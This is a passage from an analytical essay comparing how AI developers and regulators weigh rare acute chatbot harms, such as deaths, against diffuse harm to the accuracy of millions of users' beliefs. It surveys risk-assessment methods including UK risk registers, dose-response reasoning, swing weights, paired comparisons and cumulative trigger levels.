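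Google counts manipulation among its most serious risks, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers it alongside weapons, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about ten pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including threat modelling, two kinds of threshold assessment and tests by outside organisations. For ordinary content, the same report names child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information as key areas.

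These documents show that companies test for some epistemic harms as well as acute ones, so the simplest version of the complaint, that they ignore epistemic harms, is wrong. But the subjects they test still differ from Case B. Election tests check answers about voting, manipulation tests check a model's ability to persuade, and factual tests count errors. None of them measures whether people's beliefs become more or less accurate after a year of using the chatbot.

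The consequences of a bad result also differ by type of harm. Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about influence operations, and Anthropic reported this as one result among many. Anthropic responded to the same model's cyber capabilities by temporarily widening its safety margin against attempts to bypass its safeguards, which meant blocking more harmless requests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a "High" rating for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk triggers matching safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework that produces these ratings, and Anthropic's equivalent has no threshold for it, so a poor score on manipulation is less likely to delay a release at either company.

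### Enforcement and research money

Regulators have acted on both kinds of harm, though there seems to be no count of how often they act on each. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Several families had already blamed chatbots for a child's death. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had adequately warned users that its chatbot could produce false information. The Italian authority did not need to identify a victim, because consumer law can treat a missing warning as an offence in itself.

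Privacy law works in a similar way. A company can break European data protection law even if no user proves a loss, and personal data is one of the 11 categories in OpenAI's table. Companies can therefore give diffuse harm steady attention when the law imposes a duty that doesn't depend on tracing an injury. This suggests that the neglect of diffuse epistemic harm, where it exists, is partly due to the law, not only to how people think about large numbers.

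Research money is harder to compare, since a grant to study chatbot accuracy might count as computer science, education or public health. One explicit decision came in April 2025, when the US National Science Foundation, a major public funder of research, announced that it would no longer support work aimed at combating misinformation if the work could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. The decision removed a source of evidence about the size of the harm.

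### Good reasons to put acute harms first

A company might compare the two cases fairly and still favour Case A, because acute harm is often easier to prevent. Clinicians can judge a chatbot's replies to suicidal users one at a time, whereas reviewers may not recognise the errors in Case B.

The difference in cost can change which case should get the money. Suppose $1 million of work could either prevent one of the ten deaths in Case A or remove a tenth of the loss in Case B. If preventing a death is worth $14.2 million, the US transport department's figure, the two options are equally valuable when each user in Case B loses 71 cents. If the money would remove only a hundredth of the loss, it is better spent on Case B only if each user loses more than $7.10. A manager could therefore think Case B was several times worse than Case A and still be right to spend the money on Case A.

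Better evidence is another reason, since a company can spend more confidently on a safeguard it knows works. This reason is weaker than it looks, because harms that get little research funding stay poorly measured, and assessors then give them low priority for lack of good evidence. Limited evidence about Case B justifies some caution about expensive fixes, but it also makes a trial more valuable, because the result could change the decision.

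Some people would put the deaths first on principle, because they accept limited aggregation or believe that users have a right to protection from lethal advice. Others may reject this moral view, but it isn't an error about the size of the harm. This defence applies only to the version of Case B without deaths.

Freedom of expression is the most serious reason for restraint. A company that tries to correct what 200 million people believe must decide what is true, and its mistakes reach all of them. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as scientists and the American government took the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. Whichever explanation is right, Facebook had restricted debate on a question that was still unsettled. A chatbot that refused to discuss disputed claims could do the same, and people would be less likely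 to notice because its answers are private.

American law also limits what a government can require. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, and most justices held that falsehood alone does not remove a statement from constitutional protection. How far this applies to a chatbot's output is unsettled, but the ruling helps explain why lawmakers find it easier to act on fraud or physical injury, where a false statement has done further damage.

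The objection is strong against removing opinions or refusing to answer, but weak against many of the repairs that Case B needs. A chatbot doesn't silence anyone by giving the date of a statistic, saying which part of the United Kingdom a rule applies to, or citing a source that supports the claim. Nor is free expression a good reason for a company to leave old unemployment figures uncorrected. Anthropic's tests of political even-handedness address part of the worry directly.

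### How to tell bias from good reasons

The cleanest test would compare how much a company estimates it spends per death prevented for two kinds of death. Some chatbot errors may kill people whom nobody can identify, for example by putting them off a vaccine, while others may cause deaths that a family could trace to a conversation. Limited aggregation gives no reason to value these deaths differently, and rules on medical accuracy raise similar questions about speech in both cases. If the company still spent ten times as much to prevent each traceable death, after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, lawsuits and publicity would be the most likely explanation. Estimating the untraceable deaths would be difficult, but the Facebook vaccine study shows roughly how researchers might do it.

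An experiment with professional AI risk assessors could examine the psychological side. Researchers would describe the same harm to every participant, with the same evidence and cost of prevention, and randomly vary whether the victims were named, whether they could sue and how many there were. With 272 participants, the number in the Delphi survey, split into two equal groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect as small as Lee and Feeley's average would take about 3,200 people, which may be more AI risk specialists than would agree to take part, though fewer would be needed if each judged many cases.

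The timing of companies' decisions could also help show whether they respond mainly to evidence or to pressure. If mainly to evidence, work on a harm should increase after a good study has measured it; if mainly to pressure, it should increase after a lawsuit or a run of headlines, even when staff already knew the facts. Testing this would require internal records of when staff first reported a problem, how large they thought it was and when the company assigned somebody to fix it. Courts sometimes obtain such records in cases like the Raines', but they have no reason to request them for a harm that has no plaintiff.

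## How could a framework compare the two more defensibly?

A company can limit the influence of lawsuits and headlines by choosing how to compare harms before it knows which ones it will have to compare. Governments and scientists in other fields already weigh sudden disasters against slow damage, and a few deaths against tiny exposures across millions of people. Their methods would treat Case A and Case B very differently, and all of them still require someone to judge how much accurate beliefs are worth.

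### Separate lists for acute and chronic risks

The British government mostly avoids the comparison by keeping two lists. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are distinct events, such as floods and terrorist attacks, that may need an emergency response. Its Chronic Risks Analysis, first published in July 2025, covers long-term problems that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. The register included both kinds until officials removed the chronic risks from the 2023 edition.

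For each acute risk, officials describe the worst plausible version and estimate the chance that it will happen within five years, or two years if it is malicious. They then score its impact from 0 to 5 in seven areas, including human welfare and the economy, and combine these into one overall score, according to the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) includes these thresholds:

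| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

This scale also implies an exchange rate, with one death equal to about £1 million at the bottom and about £10 million at the start of level 5.

Case A's ten deaths would score 2. If each of the 200 million users in Case B lost 50 pence, the total of £100 million would score 3. But Case B is not an event, so it would go on the chronic list. Case A might not qualify as acute either, because ten separate deaths over a year don't require an emergency response the way one explosion does.

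The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes 26 chronic risks without scoring them, using published evidence, workshops about possible futures and a map of how the risks affect one another. Officials chose this approach because they consider the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for lasting, systemic problems. The entry on disinformation and misinformation reports that trust in news among British people fell from 51% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. It also describes possible futures in which people withdraw from democratic politics or become better at judging sources.

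A separate list at least gives assessors somewhere to record slow harms. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released older guidance for the classified assessment behind the register. Under that guidance, a risk that scored 0 in several impact categories was unlikely to be included.

The difficulty arises when both kinds of risk compete for one budget. A department that wants money for flood defences can cite a score and a likelihood, while one that wants money to reduce misinformation has only a description. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a UK House of Lords committee report, records a proposal from John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, to match funding to a risk's position on the register's grid of likelihood and impact. Chronic risks no longer have a position on that grid, so they would get nothing under his rule. Scores may matter less in practice, though. The National Audit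 Office's *Government resilience* found limited evidence that risk assessments influenced how officials allocated money for extreme weather.

The government has partly reconnected the lists by requiring people responsible for an acute risk to show how chronic risks worsen it (UK Government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). If the errors in Case B made people ignore flood warnings, those errors could raise the score for flooding, but the users' loss of accuracy would still have no score of its own.

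The main attraction of separate lists is that they need little data, but they make it easy to move an awkward risk to the list that doesn't require numbers. The think tank CLTR complained in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) that the acute list left out AI, even though AI can worsen accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation. The most serious objection is that separate lists only postpone the comparison until the budget meeting, where people might not record how they made it.

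### Small exposures across large populations

Britain lists episodes of poor air quality as an acute risk with a moderate impact score. It lists everyday air pollution as a chronic risk with no impact score, even though official estimates link it to tens of thousands of British deaths a year.

Those estimates are statistical, and the basic calculation is:

Extra deaths = population × yearly death rate × proportional increase in the death rate

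Suppose one extra microgram of fine particles per cubic metre of air raises the death rate by 0.8%, which is roughly what large studies suggest. In a country of 60 million people where 1% die each year, that means 4,800 extra deaths a year.

The same kind of sum is possible for radiation. The usual estimate is that one sievert, a large dose, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. One microsievert is a millionth of that, or about four hours of natural background radiation. If 200 million people each received one extra microsievert, the sum would be:

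200,000,000 × 0.000001 × 5% = 10 deaths

That is the death toll in Case A. But the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most national regulators follow, called it unreasonable in its Publication 103 to calculate cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations, because the result hides large biological and statistical uncertainties (ICRP, 2007). The commission still assumes, when setting safety rules, that risk rises in proportion to dose even at low levels.

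The two fields differ mainly in how close the studied exposures are to the ones in question. Air-pollution researchers have compared death rates among people breathing ordinary city air. One American study followed about 8,000 adults in six cities for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. An extra microgram therefore adds to exposures that researchers have studied. Much of the evidence on radiation comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, and that evidence is weak below about 100 millisieverts, which is 100,000 times the dose in the example.

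The difference is not absolute, since the US Environmental Protection Agency now also says that the monetary values once placed on cleaner air were falsely precise.

Epistemic harm resembles air pollution only where researchers have measured the effects of realistic exposure. The Facebook vaccine study came fairly close, though it measured intentions rather than deaths. The evidence is weaker for ordinary errors about pensions or public spending than for low doses of radiation, because scientists know that high doses of radiation kill, but nobody has measured the harm from these errors at any level of exposure. Multiplying a guessed death rate by 200 million users is the kind of calculation the commission advises against.

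Totals can still help in choosing between ways of reducing the same kind of harm. ICRP (2021) describes collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, as a valuable tool for choosing between ways of protecting people. A chatbot developer could similarly estimate the total number of false beliefs that two versions of its product would create and release the better one, without converting the beliefs into deaths. It would need data on how often each version makes errors, how many people see them and how many believe them. The estimates would help the developer reduce the harm in Case B, but not decide whether Case B is worse than Case A.

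A company could also abuse a rule against adding up trivial exposures by dividing one large harm into many parts and calling each part trivial. The strongest objection, from the *Green Book*, is that leaving a harm out in effect values it at zero.

### Swing weights

Another approach is to ask people to state the trade-off directly. In multi-criteria analysis, assessors score each option on several criteria, multiply the scores by weights and add the results. David Nutt and colleagues used this method in 2010 to rank 20 drugs by the harm they do in Britain. Alcohol came first with 72 points and heroin second with 55. On harm to users alone, heroin scored 34 and alcohol 26, so the ranking depended on how much weight the assessors gave to harm to other people.

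The weights are meaningless unless raters know what range each criterion covers. Someone asked whether deaths matter more than accuracy will say yes, but the answer doesn't show how many deaths or how much accuracy they have in mind. With swing weights, raters compare improvements, or swings, from the worst to the best point on each scale. For the two cases, they would compare preventing all ten deaths with preventing the entire loss of accuracy.

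Suppose a company can fund only one of two projects. Crisis safeguards would prevent eight of the ten deaths and remove 10% of the accuracy loss, while improving general answers would prevent two deaths and remove 50% of the loss. All these figures are invented.

| | Crisis safeguards | Better general answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score for deaths | 80 | 20 |
| Score for accuracy | 10 | 50 |
| Total with 60% of the weight on deaths | 52 | 32 |
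| Total with 40% of the weight on deaths | 38 | 38 |
| Total with 30% of the weight on deaths | 31 | 41 |

The ranking flips when deaths have 40% of the weight. Removing the whole accuracy loss is then worth 1.5 times as much as preventing all ten deaths, which at $10 million per death is $150 million, or 75 cents per user. This is higher than the break-even value of 50 cents because the safeguards' lead on deaths (60 points) is larger than the other project's lead on accuracy (40 points).

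An assessor can manipulate the result by changing the range. Suppose she redefines the worst point for accuracy as a loss ten times larger than Case B. The projects' accuracy scores fall to 1 and 5. If the weights stay at 40% for deaths and 60% for accuracy, crisis safeguards now win by about 33 points to 11, although neither the projects nor anyone's values have changed. Raters should then give accuracy much more weight, but they may not notice that they need to.

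The method also requires an estimate of how much accuracy each project would restore, and nobody can yet make that estimate for a real chatbot. People who accept limited aggregation have a deeper objection, because they give slight losses no weight against deaths.

### Paired comparisons

Raters may find it easier to say which of two outcomes is worse than to choose a percentage. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that measures ill health, used such comparisons to assess 220 health conditions. Its researchers asked roughly 30,000 people which of two hypothetical people was healthier, then used the answers to place the conditions on a common scale.

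A study could compare Case B with one, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, asking different people about different pairs. The number at which half the raters consider Case B worse would be an exchange rate. If that number were four, most raters would put Case A first.

The percentages are easy to misread. If 90% of raters think ten deaths are worse than Case B, that shows wide agreement but not how much worse they think the deaths are. Almost everyone would also agree that ten deaths are worse than nine, even though the difference is only one death.

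This method needs many raters but no prior agreement on a unit. Its results could depend heavily on wording, since Case B can be described as "200 million people misinformed" or as "a change that no user notices", and the first sounds far worse. The strongest objection is that some people's judgements may not fit on one scale. Someone who accepts limited aggregation could rank three harms in a cycle, and a statistical model would treat this as random error even if it reflected a considered moral view.

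### Ranking harms without numbers

The index in *AI Harmonics* needs only a ranking of severity. It is based on the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, and is meant to show how concentrated each type of harm is among the most severely affected groups. The paper applies it to 816 expert annotations of reported AI incidents.

For each type of harm, the first step is to calculate the share of annotations involving each of nine groups. The groups are then put in order of how serious harm to them would be. In the paper's illustrative order, artists are lowest, users are sixth, vulnerable groups seventh, the public sector eighth and the general public highest. The index is the area under a curve built from the shares and the ranks, which works out as:

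Index = (average rank − ½) ÷ number of groups

Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85. Physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm 0.51.

The index is meant for whole categories of harm, but applying it to the two cases shows what it leaves out. If the victims in both are recorded as users, both score (6 − ½) ÷ 9 = 0.61. If an assessor records the victims in Case B as the general public, that case's score rises to 0.94. Severity is ranked by the group harmed, not by the injury, so ten deaths and ten bruises among users get the same score. The number of people harmed in each incident doesn't affect the score either.

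The index also doesn't measure concentration in the ordinary sense. A harm spread evenly across all nine groups scores 0.5, while one that falls entirely on artists scores only 0.06. The method is meant to use only the order, but averaging ranks treats every step between ranks as equal.

*AI Harmonics* tests the order of groups by swapping neighbouring ones at random. Even after five swaps, the ranking of harms hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. But moving the general public from the top to the bottom would take eight swaps, and its position matters most for a diffuse harm. When the paper allows any order, the scores for political and physical harm can each fall anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, so whoever chooses the order has a great deal of influence over the result.

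The method's data requirements are modest, but it relies on recorded incidents, and Case B would probably never produce one. It is most useful for finding out which groups the reported harms affect, and is a poor way to compare a death with a false belief.

### Measuring many releases together

A company that reviews each new model separately can miss damage that builds up across releases. Suppose it investigates only if a release lowers users' scores on a 100-point test of public knowledge by at least 0.5 points. Five releases that each lower scores by 0.2 points would all pass, although together they lower scores by a full point.

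The remedy is to measure the total change from a fixed starting date and agree in advance how to respond at certain levels. The company might investigate after a fall of half a point and delay its next release after a fall of one point. Radiation protection already works partly this way. The ICRP dose limits apply to a person's combined exposure from all regulated sources in planned situations, so a nuclear plant can't treat its own small contribution as the only one.

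Trigger levels also imply an exchange rate. If the company would delay a release after either ten deaths or a one-point fall in knowledge, it treats the two as equally good reasons to delay.

Larger total effects are easier to detect. If scores typically vary by 20 points from person to person, a trial in this example needs about 160,000 people in each group to detect the effect of one release, but only 6,400 to detect the combined effect of five. However, the trial of five releases would have to last much longer.

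Without a comparison group, an indicator can be badly misleading. For example, most of the period when British trust in news was falling came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Using many indicators also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company tracks 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

Companies could also cheat by training their models on the test questions or by starting a new baseline with every product, so an independent body should choose the questions and keep them secret. The hardest problem is assigning responsibility. If public knowledge declines in a country where people use chatbots from five companies, the indicator cannot show which chatbot caused the decline, and a rule that stopped all five companies would punish the one with the most accurate chatbot along with the rest.

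### What an assessment should report

Five pieces of information would let outsiders identify the trade-off in whichever method an assessor uses. The last column gives an invented example for Case A and Case B.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | What the numbers measure | Deaths, and what users would pay for accuracy |
| Time horizon | The period of use, and how long its effects count | One year of use, with effects counted for five years |
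| Combining rule | How losses to different people count together | Add all losses, however small |
| Break-even value | The loss per person at which the ranking changes | 50 cents per user, at $10 million per death |
| Uncertainty | The plausible range, and whether the ranking changes within it | Zero to $5 per user, so either case could be worse |

The choice of time horizon can hide a trade-off, because a death is complete on the day it happens but a false belief may go on causing bad decisions for years. Suppose the break-even value is 50 cents per user and a false belief costs each user 20 cents a year. The loss is below break-even after one year and twice break-even after five. An assessor who refuses to add up slight losses has no break-even value to report, but she can say so under the combining rule and state how serious a loss must be before she counts it.

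Companies have a strong reason not to publish any of this. A 1973 Ford memo about fuel leaks in rollovers compared the benefit of preventing burn deaths, valued at $200,000 each, with the cost of an $11 improvement to every vehicle. The $200,000 figure came from the federal safety regulator, but critics have cited the memo ever since as proof of the company's callousness. An AI company that wrote down how many slightly misinformed users it considered equivalent to one death could expect the same treatment from reporters and lawyers for victims' families. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring every developer to report the same five items, so that no company would be alone in stating its trade-off.
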